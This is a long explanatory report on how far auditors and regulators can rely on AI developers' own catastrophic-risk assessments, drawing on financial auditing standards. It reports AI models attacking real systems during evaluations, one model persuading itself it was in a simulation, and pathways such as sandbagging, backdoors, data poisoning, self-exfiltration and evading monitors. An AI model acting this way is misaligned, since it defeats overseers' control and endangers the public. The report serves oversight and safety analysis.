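# How far outside overseers can rely on AI developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk

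## What does it mean to rely on a developer's own risk assessment?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also do most of the work of judging how dangerous those systems are. They study whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into important computer networks or act against its operators' intentions, and they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This work is a developer's self-assessment. Its most serious part concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage.

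Overseers outside the company, such as auditors, regulators and evaluators who test models, also have to judge its safety on behalf of customers, governments or the public. Most of them start from what the developer has written. An overseer relies on a self-assessment when it accepts some part of the assessment without establishing that part independently. Reliance comes in degrees, so a regulator might accept a developer's test scores but reject the developer's conclusions from them.

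Developers publish three main kinds of document about catastrophic risks. A safety framework is a policy on the thresholds, tests and safeguards the developer will use for severe risks. A risk report sets out how much risk the developer's models pose and gives the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The steps of a self-assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, evaluate them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. Before either stage, the developer has to decide which harms to look at and work out how each could happen.

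For biological weapons, for example, a developer begins with risk identification and puts such weapons on its list of risks. It then writes a threat model, which might describe a person with some laboratory training who uses an AI model to get past the practical difficulties that usually defeat attempts to build such weapons. Next it sets a threshold, such as the point at which a model would give substantial help with weapons development. To find out whether a model has reached that threshold, the developer asks it questions about laboratory protocols that stand in for those practical difficulties. If the model does well, the developer judges its safeguards, which may include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones). Finally, the developer concludes whether the risk is acceptable.

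Each step of the assessment relies on the previous one being right. A team can run its laboratory questions flawlessly and still learn little if they measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to build a weapon. If the developer left a harm off its initial list, it has no threshold, test or safeguard for that harm.

### Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It covers the period to 15 July and deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic examines three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter is the most formal.

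A misaligned model is one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's threat model concerns an AI model with extensive access inside an organisation that tampers, on its own initiative, with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later. Altering the results of safety research would be one case. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort across safety research (known as sandbagging)
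- sabotaging particular safety projects
- planting backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers and running there
- running undetected inside the company's own systems
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divides the total expected harm into three parts. The first is possible unintended harm through the eight pathways. The second is possible unintended harm through other pathways, which Anthropic calls low because it considers its threat modelling sufficient (Claim 7). The third is possible harm from misalignment deliberately engineered by a person or another AI model. Anthropic also calls this low, arguing that a capable backdoor is hard to insert unnoticed and that few people would have a motive (Claim 8).

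Most of the chapter deals with the eight pathways. Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from severe misalignment that it may have missed, and divides the latter into pervasive misalignment, which would show across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would show only on particular ones. For each kind, the estimate is in essence a product:

expected harm = likelihood that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

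| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: Anthropic has observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with likelihood (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

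A product is small if any one of its factors is small enough, so Anthropic does not have to show that every factor is small. It concedes that known misalignment exists but argues that the harm is limited and the safeguards are adequate. For pervasive misalignment, its argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, because Anthropic gives no figure for the harm and has only moderate confidence in its safeguards.

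Much of the table depends on Claim 1, which does not appear in it. In that claim, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. A model's clean record is real evidence only if the model could not hide its behaviour well. Claim 3 relies on this directly. Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways, believes it would have noticed any, and infers that the newer models probably lack it too. It adds that when its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was not subtle. Anthropic has become less confident of that last point since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

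Multiplying the low numbers in the table gives a very low one, but the numbers are not independent, because they share a dependence on Claim 1. A model with strong covert capabilities could both hide its misalignment and evade the safeguards, which would raise several of the numbers together.

Anthropic concludes overall that the risk is low. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), which also proceeds from a threat model to numbered claims, rated the risk "very low". In April, Anthropic kept that rating in an update on its model Mythos Preview but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. The testing step has also become weaker. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability.

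### Four grades of reliance

One part of this argument is the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a model that tried to do serious harm inside the company. For harms that staff could still reverse, Anthropic supports this claim (within Claim 5) with a chain of four steps. A model that attempts harm would probably do so more than once. Many of the attempts would happen in places that are monitored. The monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then probably act in time. An overseer can treat the claim about monitoring in four ways.

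An overseer can accept the developer's conclusion, for example by recording that monitoring works because Anthropic has said so. This takes little work, but the overseer also adopts every mistake the developer made. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models, including Mythos 5, had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In its analysis of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An overseer who had simply adopted the result of that auditing would have had no warning either.

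An overseer can accept the developer's evidence and redo the reasoning. Suppose that monitors catch any single attempt with probability *p* and that *n* attempts occur where they are watching. If the attempts are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30% and ten attempts, that is about 3%. But if the attempts share a blind spot, so that the monitors catch either all ten or none, the chance of missing them all is still 70%. The overseer can therefore see, without new data, that the conclusion depends on independence. It can also see that the argument would fail for irreversible harms, where one success may be enough. Anthropic addresses those harms with a separate argument.

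The office of US Representative Casar did something similar with the 2026 incidents in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, which started from the company's own account. By that account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office concluded that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. This inference is stronger for evaluation runs, where the incidents took place, than for the everyday internal use that Claim 5 mostly concerns. The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.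 Reasoning written out this openly is no sign of covert capability, so on that reading the incident is evidence against the claim about detection but not against Claim 1.

An overseer who redoes a developer's reasoning may still reach the same result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but still affirmed that the risk is low.

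An overseer that doubts the facts in an assessment can test a sample of them. To check monitoring, for example, it could read a random batch of transcripts that the monitors passed, or insert transcripts of known bad behaviour and count how many the monitors flag. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice for capability tests, in which outside assessors rerun tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

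Sampling can expose errors that reasoning alone would miss. The chemical and biological chapter of the August report contains an example. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats. An analyst who assumed the classifiers covered this traffic could have reasoned soundly and still been wrong. Sending a few forbidden requests through a contractor's account would probably have revealed the gap, but only if the overseer had known to include contractors in its sample.

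The most demanding option is for the overseer to produce its own evidence. It would design its own attacks on the monitors, choose how to measure success and report which attacks got through. It would still depend on the developer for access and for assurance that the monitors it attacked are the ones in daily use.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

These four approaches involve two kinds of work, which Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes in an essay on third-party risk assessment. Generating facts means producing new information, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities or trying to break into a company's network. Analysing evidence means working out what the available facts imply about risk. Shlegeris puts the researcher David Rein's attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors in the first group, METR's review of Anthropic's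 sabotage risk report in the second, and METR's Frontier Risk Report in both.

He finds it odd that papers on AI auditing so often merge the two, since they probably require very different skills. He also expects that, when the risks are greatest, outsiders should generate only a fairly small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. An analyst will then be several steps removed from any particular test, and will gain little from working in the same organisation as the people who probe the company's security.

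The distinction shows what a given outside check leaves to the developer. An evaluator may independently measure a model's hacking ability and report the score, but the developer still decides what the score means. An analyst who critiques the developer's argument line by line may be relying entirely on the developer's numbers. A claim such as "our monitoring would catch this behaviour" needs both kinds of scrutiny, though different organisations can provide them.

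An auditor may see confidential evidence and publish only its conclusion, so readers have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as the developer's facts. Shlegeris calls this practice "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism. If the developer discloses nothing, the assessor has to make a best guess or give a low score. Guessing rewards a company for hiding poor performance, but a low score may be unfair. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff after it marked Google down on security for disclosing little.

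### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support. The levels differ largely in what the auditor takes on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The authors consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The authors propose this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor does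 not assume that the company is honest and can rule out deception on any matter of substance.

According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. So even the best audit available today cannot rule out that the company has misled the auditor about something important. In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor the company presents, and an AAL-2 auditor could also ask for internal records of where it runs. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that no significant use of the model escapes the monitor, including any use the company wanted to conceal.

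An assurance level describes a whole audit, while the four grades of reliance apply to individual claims. One audit can therefore involve several grades. For example, auditors might run new tests of the monitors but accept what the company says about its training data without checking it.

### Why some reliance is unavoidable

The developer holds the models, training records and usage logs, and employs many of the people who understand them. Anthropic's 60-page pilot report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 took six months of analysis and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). An outside team repeating the exercise would need the same six months and answers from the same hundreds of people.

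More access would reduce this dependence but not end it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum speaks for the companies under assessment and has an interest in stressing these difficulties. But Brundage and his co-authors, several of whom work for organisations that assess developers, also accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. They object that access usually comes through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

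Some evidence will stay out of public view under any arrangement. In its April update, Anthropic redacted text that it expected would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Readers of the public version have to trust that the missing passages do not change the argument. The same problem applies to facts that were never in the document. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed in August, including some alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. He was moderately reassured, but only on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot check from the report alone.

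## How do financial auditors decide how much of a client's work to accept?

Financial auditors have been deciding how far to rely on a company's own work for much longer than AI evaluators have. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether those accounts are right in every respect that matters. The auditor cannot redo a year of bookkeeping, so they work from figures that nearly all come from the company, and use judgment to choose which ones to check and how thoroughly.

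The main rules outside the United States are the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 200, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets out the aims of an audit. It defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what its accounting rules require. A misstatement, including an omission, is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement. This assurance is high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

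To keep the cost of an audit manageable, auditors put most of their effort where a material error is most likely, an approach called risk-based auditing. In a clothing retailer's accounts, for example, the auditor can confirm the cash balance with the bank in a few minutes. The value of unsold stock needs far more of the auditor's time because it depends on what managers think last season's coats will sell for.

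### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple model for deciding how much testing is enough:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong.
- Inherent risk is the chance that an item contains a material misstatement, before anyone takes the company's own checks into account.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent such a misstatement, or to find and correct it in time.
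- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss a material misstatement that is there.

The auditor has direct control only over detection risk. It therefore decides how much audit risk it can tolerate, assesses inherent risk and control risk, and works out how good its own tests have to be:

allowed detection risk = tolerated audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose an auditor tolerates an audit risk of 5%. It sets inherent risk at 100%, giving no credit for the item being easy to get right. It believes the company's controls catch half of all material errors, so control risk is 50%. The auditor's tests may then miss up to 10% of material errors (5% ÷ 50%). If the auditor gives the controls no credit, control risk rises to 100% and the tests may miss only 5%. If control risk is 50% but the auditor tolerates an audit risk of only 0.1%, the tests may miss no more than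 0.2% of material errors, or one in 500.

The table also illustrates the work involved if one record in a hundred contains a material error, and the auditor picks records at random and recognises every error it sees. The chance of finding no error in *n* records is then about 0.99ⁿ.

| Tolerated audit risk | Inherent risk | Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Records to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
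| 5% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% | 0.2% | 619 |

In this example, the auditor tests 69 fewer records when the client's controls are good. The model therefore quantifies how much less an auditor tests when it trusts the client's checks more.

The multiplication works only if detection risk means the chance of missing the errors that the company's controls have already missed. Suppose the auditor's tests miss 10% of all material errors, and the controls miss every one of those errors too. Audit risk is then 10%, twice what the auditor intended. The same problem could easily arise if an AI overseer reused the developer's test questions, since both would miss any danger that the questions fail to reveal.

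Even in finance, the arithmetic is a guide to judgement. ISA 200 describes audit risk only as "a function of" the other risks, and auditors may express these in words such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages.

### What the international standards require

The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* covers how auditors assess risk. National bodies adopt the international standards, often with few changes. For example, the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) reproduces ISA 315 in full.

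Under ISA 315, the auditor has to understand how the company identifies risks relevant to its accounts, how it judges their significance and likelihood, and how it responds to them. The auditor then evaluates whether that process suits the company's nature and complexity. If the auditor finds a risk of material misstatement that management missed, the auditor has to consider whether the company's process should have caught it. If so, the auditor has to find out why it did not and reconsider the process as a whole, since the omission is also evidence about how well management identifies risks.

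ISA 315 also requires auditors to assess risk as if the company's controls did not exist (the 100% row in the table), unless they plan to test whether those controls work in practice. They must not design their procedures in a way that favours evidence confirming what management has said.

ISA 540 (Revised) covers accounting estimates, such as a bank's expected loan losses, where the right figure cannot be confirmed from an invoice. The auditor has to do at least one of three things: examine later events that show how the estimate turned out, test the method, assumptions and data behind management's figure, or develop an independent figure or range. The auditor also compares management's past estimates with what happened and looks for signs of bias, such as a series of judgements that all raise profits.

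A developer's claim about catastrophic risk is much more like a bank's estimate of loan losses than a bank balance. But a bank can compare last year's forecast with the loans that went bad, while an AI developer that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will probably see no catastrophe that year, whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in fifty. An overseer therefore mostly has to test the developer's method or make its own estimate.

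ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, covers management's experts. These are specialists in fields other than accounting whose work a company uses to prepare its accounts, such as an actuary who calculates what the company owes in pensions. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and judge whether it is suitable evidence for the figure in question. A biosecurity consultant hired by an AI developer to interpret its laboratory tests would be in much the same position as the actuary.

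The most detailed rules on reliance are in IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Internal auditors work for the company and check its governance, risk management and controls. An external auditor may use their work only if they meet three conditions:

- their position in the company supports their objectivity, for example because they report to the board and have no operational duties
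- they are competent as a group
- they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control

If a team fails any one of these criteria, the auditor cannot use its work at all. A highly skilled team is still ruled out if it answers to the managers it is checking, as is an independent team that lacks the necessary skills.

Even when internal auditors meet all three conditions, the external auditor has to use less of their work as the risk rises and as the work calls for more judgement, and it has to redo some of what they did. It can accept work such as watching a stock count or tracing a transaction through the accounting system, but it must make the significant judgements itself, including how high the risks of material misstatement are, whether the tests were sufficient and whether the major estimates are sound. It remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

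Under ISA 610, people with operational duties ordinarily cannot count as internal auditors, however carefully they check things. The external auditor treats their checks as part of the company's controls and does not rely on them until someone has tested them. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer's safety team that builds a model's safeguards and then evaluates them would not count as internal auditors. An overseer would have to test the team's favourable results before relying on them.

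### The 2026 proposals

Some of these standards are being revised. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to ISA 500 and two related standards, ISA 330 (how auditors respond to the risks they find) and ISA 520 (analytical procedures). Comments are open until 15 December. According to its work plan (IAASB, 2026), the IAASB aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027, so the existing versions still apply. The plan also includes a review of how ISA 540 has worked in practice, due to finish by the end of 2026.

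Auditors currently have to "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. The IAASB's proposals would require them to evaluate this, looking where appropriate at the information's accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. Auditors would also have to obtain evidence of reliability, by testing the controls over the information or in some other way. The IAASB also wants to drop a passage in ISA 200 about accepting records and documents as genuine.

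One IAASB proposal goes in the opposite direction. It would remove the requirement in the current ISA 330 that auditors run some tests of their own on every material category in the accounts, even those they consider low-risk. The IAASB argues that ISA 315 now makes the initial risk assessment more robust, and it would add a final check on whether the evidence is sufficient. This may be reasonable for a retailer's accounts, but an overseer of catastrophic AI risk has good reason to keep the existing requirement, because it protects against a mistake in the risk assessment itself. If a developer wrongly rates a threat as negligible and the overseer agrees, nobody will look at it again under a rule that directs effort only towards high-rated threats.

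### Looking for what is missing

Checking every debt in a company's books will not reveal a debt that the company left out. To address this problem of completeness, auditors start from another record that should include any missing items and check whether each item in it appears in the accounts.

*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies in the United States, gives two examples of how to test for missing records. To find unrecorded bills, an auditor can check what the company's payments after the end of the year were for. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment was recorded as a sale. Sampling the recorded sales would not reveal the missing ones, however large the sample.

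ISA 315 also requires auditors, at the end of the risk assessment, to go back over the material categories they did not consider significant and check whether they were right. This is possible because the accounts list the categories, so an auditor can go through the balance sheet line by line.

Parts of an AI risk report can be checked in the same way. For example, contractors' conversations ran for almost a year without Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. An overseer that sampled conversations from the classifiers' logs would have found nothing wrong, because the logs did not include the contractors' conversations. If it had started from server or billing records of all conversations and checked which had gone through a classifier, it would probably have found the gap without suspecting contractors in particular. Records of computing use could similarly show whether a developer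 had run a model that its report does not mention.

An overseer has no equivalent of a shipping document to check a developer's threat models against, because no independent record exists of all the ways an AI system could cause mass deaths. It can compare the developer's list with those of other developers, consult specialists and study past incidents. These checks may reveal omissions, but they can't show that the list is complete, and they will tend to miss harms that nobody has thought of yet.

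### Accounting rules and observable errors

Besides completeness, a financial auditor can usually count on an agreed set of accounting rules and a common unit, money. ISA 200 defines a misstatement by reference to those rules, so an auditor and a client who disagree about a figure at least share a standard for settling the argument. Measuring errors in money lets the auditor add them up and set a limit on the total. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a group of a thousand and finds overstatements totalling $3,000. The auditor multiplies by twenty to estimate an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole group, then compares this with the amount of error it can tolerate.

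AI developers and their overseers have no comparable rules for catastrophic risk. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, by Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), argues that an audit needs an agreed "proof proposition", meaning the statement the audit is meant to establish. One of its examples is whether there is any possibility that an AI system may harm its user, which no auditor could honestly rule out. A usable proposition would have to state which harm, how likely and under what conditions, and the field has not agreed on any of these. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe both the standards and the evaluation methods for advanced AI as nascent.

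An overseer can fall back on the developer's own safety framework and check whether the developer did what it promised. An auditor can answer that question, but the developer wrote the rules, and an audit of compliance cannot show that a threshold was too high to begin with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also evaluate developers against regulation and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures instead of validating the ones the company selected. That would give auditors a good deal more discretion than a financial auditor would normally have or want.

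Financial auditors also find many misstatements in ordinary audits, which clients then correct, and over the years a firm learns which kinds of account tend to go wrong. Because of that experience, its assessments of inherent risk are more than guesses. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so overseers have no record of the errors that matter most.

There is a growing record of AI developers' smaller errors. In one monitoring error, Anthropic failed for about three months to notice that its models had attacked real systems during evaluations. An overseer can use such cases to learn how often a developer's factual claims are wrong, and why. It cannot learn directly from them how often a claim that catastrophe is unlikely is wrong. The two kinds of error may have quite different causes, such as a missing log entry for the first and a missing threat model for the second.

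Another difference is that financial statements describe the past. ISA 200 points out that a clean opinion gives no assurance that the company will survive, whereas an AI overseer's opinion matters mainly for what it implies about the future.

### Estimating the factors for an AI risk report

To use the audit risk model, an overseer first has to decide what counts as a material misstatement in a risk report. A reasonable counterpart to the accounting definition would be a claim so wrong that correcting it would change a decision about releasing or restricting an AI model. Audit risk is then the chance that the overseer endorses a report containing such a claim, not the chance of a catastrophe.

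Inherent risk is the easiest factor to deal with, because the overseer can set it at 100%. ISA 315 lists complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty and management bias as features that make an item prone to misstatement. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk has the first four to a high degree, and the developer has a commercial interest in the answer, which could bias it, so nothing about the subject justifies a figure below 100%.

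An overseer can measure control risk for narrow controls, for example by planting transcripts of misbehaviour to test a developer's monitors. The result applies only to misbehaviour like that in the transcripts. For broader controls, such as an internal committee that reviews whether the list of threats is adequate, the overseer has no known errors to plant. An overseer that follows ISA 315 would give such a committee no credit and set control risk at 100% for that part of the report.

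The model's main weakness is its treatment of detection risk. The calculation of 619 records assumed that the auditor recognises every error it sees. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, which comes from examining only some of the records, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing a test unsuited to its purpose. Under AS 2315, good planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. (An amended version of this paragraph of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.) Before a 2010 amendment, a footnote to the standard's appendix assumed that nonsampling risk was negligible.

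For AI, the risk that a test measures the wrong thing is not negligible, and it may well be the largest part of the problem. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 3% chance that a developer's laboratory questions measure the wrong skill and so reveal nothing useful. Asking more questions of the same kind does not reduce that chance. With inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, audit risk cannot fall below 1.5%, which is fifteen times the 0.1% in the last row of the table.

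So an overseer can estimate some of the factors for some of the claims in a risk report, such as the probability that the monitors run where the developer says they run. But it has no defensible way to estimate the probability that the developer has thought of every serious threat. If it guesses that number and multiplies it by two better ones, the result is still a guess.

### The case for borrowing the method anyway

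One objection to borrowing from financial audit is that people would expect too much from anything called an audit. Ema and colleagues list mismatched expectations about what an AI audit can assure among the obstacles to conducting one, and stating audit risk as a percentage would make this worse. Financial auditing has also failed badly at times, including in Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. It is also slow. Gomez and colleagues cite 2024 figures that put major AI model releases roughly 110 days apart, so an annual opinion could be out of date for most of the time before the next one.

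These are good reasons not to use the percentages or the annual cycle for AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions stop being true, which would solve much of the timing problem. The rest of the method is more useful than the formula, and most of it needs no numbers.

Financial auditors give no credit for controls they haven't tested. Under the same rule, an overseer would assess the risk as though a safeguard were absent if the developer described it but offered no way to check it. Without such a rule, a developer tends to get nearly as much credit for a well-written description of a safeguard as for a working one. With the rule, the developer can improve its position by allowing a test.

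ISA 610 offers a sensible division of labour for AI oversight. An overseer can accept transcripts, test runs and usage counts from a developer's internal team if the team is competent and independent and the overseer redoes some of the work. The overseer should decide for itself which threats matter and whether the tests were sufficient. Outside reviewers are often tempted to check the data themselves and leave those judgments to the developer, because checking a test score is easier than questioning whether the test was the right one.

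The overseer can also use the model to decide where more effort will help. If its main worry is sampling, it should examine more transcripts. If it worries that the tests measure the wrong thing or that the list of threats is too short, more transcripts won't help, and it needs different tests or different people. The hypothetical 3% above illustrates this. Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine items that are too important to sample. Claims about irreversible harm are obvious candidates for the same treatment.

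Finally, a financial auditor can finish without reaching a conclusion. ISA 200 requires an auditor who cannot obtain reasonable assurance to disclaim an opinion, or resign where the law permits, if a qualified opinion would not be enough. An AI overseer with the same duty could confirm that a developer's monitoring works as described but decline to give an opinion on whether the developer's list of catastrophic threats is complete.

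## How do developers choose which catastrophic risks to assess, and what have they missed?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a safety framework that lists the severe risks the company will assess. The lists are short, and no two are the same. The frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), rewritten as version 3.0 in February 2026; the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached its third version in September 2025; and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025.

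| Developer | Severe risks on the list | Left off | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel; sabotage by misaligned models; automated AI research | Cyber-attacks; radiological and nuclear weapons | Concentrates on a few salient risks; considers cyber-attacks not catastrophic enough on their own |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks; AI self-improvement | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards are research topics without thresholds | Tracks only risks that meet five criteria |
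| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Harms that it does not trace to a particular model capability | Starts from capabilities that could lead to severe harm |
| Meta (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks | Nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control, which it added in April 2026 | Includes only outcomes that meet four criteria |

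OpenAI chooses which risks to track largely by five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible before AI) and either too sudden to respond to or impossible to undo. Meta's four criteria in 2025 were nearly the same, but did not require the harm to be measurable. Each criterion is sensible, but together they make developers less likely to track the harms that people understand least. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails OpenAI's second criterion, however severe it would be, and one that builds up slowly can fail the last.

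The companies also keep more than one list of risks. According to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI has a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyber-attacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI therefore treats manipulation as a severe risk in this framework but leaves it out of its other policy. Anthropic also has a second framework, and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends it as necessary for flexibility. An overseer who wants to know whether a developer assesses a particular risk therefore has to ask which document covers it and what follows from its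 being listed there.

It is not always clear who inside a company is responsible for the list of risks it assesses. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most extreme risks, and had given the biological and cyber work to other groups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, each group now assesses its own subject, and it may be nobody's job to look for risks that no group covers.

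### Why Anthropic left out cyber-attacks

Anthropic is the only one of the four developers without cyber-attacks on its list. In its February report, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a small number of salient catastrophic risks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it argues more specifically that cyber-attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. This argument has some merit. An attack that shuts down a pipeline or a hospital network can do great damage, but engineers can usually restore the systems, whereas an engineered pathogen would keep spreading.

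Mowshowitz accepts the logic of excluding cyber risk but still finds the exclusion odd, and thinks Anthropic has to deal with the risk in practice. When the category disappeared from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February, he wondered in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* whether Anthropic had dropped it because its models would pass every test. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Google both treat cyber risk as a core test.

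A more serious objection to the words "on their own" is that cyber capability may rarely cause a catastrophe by itself, but it makes several of the eight pathways to catastrophic misalignment on Anthropic's list easier. Anthropic restricted its model Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should treat this ability as a loss-of-control risk and not only as something criminals might misuse. A model would probably need to break through security to copy itself to outside computers or to keep running unseen on the company's own, and both are on Anthropic's list.

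Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). It concludes that the danger goes well beyond AI writing new exploits, because attackers with fewer resources can now work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack. None of these cases was a catastrophe, so they do not refute Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, but they make it harder to treat the subject as settled.

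Anthropic still takes cyber risk into account despite the exclusion. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably lost much of its lead by waiting. But because cyber-attacks are not among the core threat models, the August report contains no overall argument about them that an overseer could check. The overseer can see Anthropic's decisions about cyber risk, but not the reasoning that Anthropic would have had to write down in a formal chapter.

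The August report also shows that the boundary between listed and unlisted threats is awkward, because evidence from outside the listed threats changed the conclusion about the listed ones. Anthropic cited the recent cyber incidents when it raised its misalignment rating to "low", although its argument does not account for them. It maintained that the argument itself probably still supports "very low".

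### The claim that the list is sufficient

Anthropic claims that its threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient (Claim 7), which is weaker than claiming that the eight pathways are the only ones. The claim could still be true if there were a ninth pathway, as long as the expected harm from it was low.

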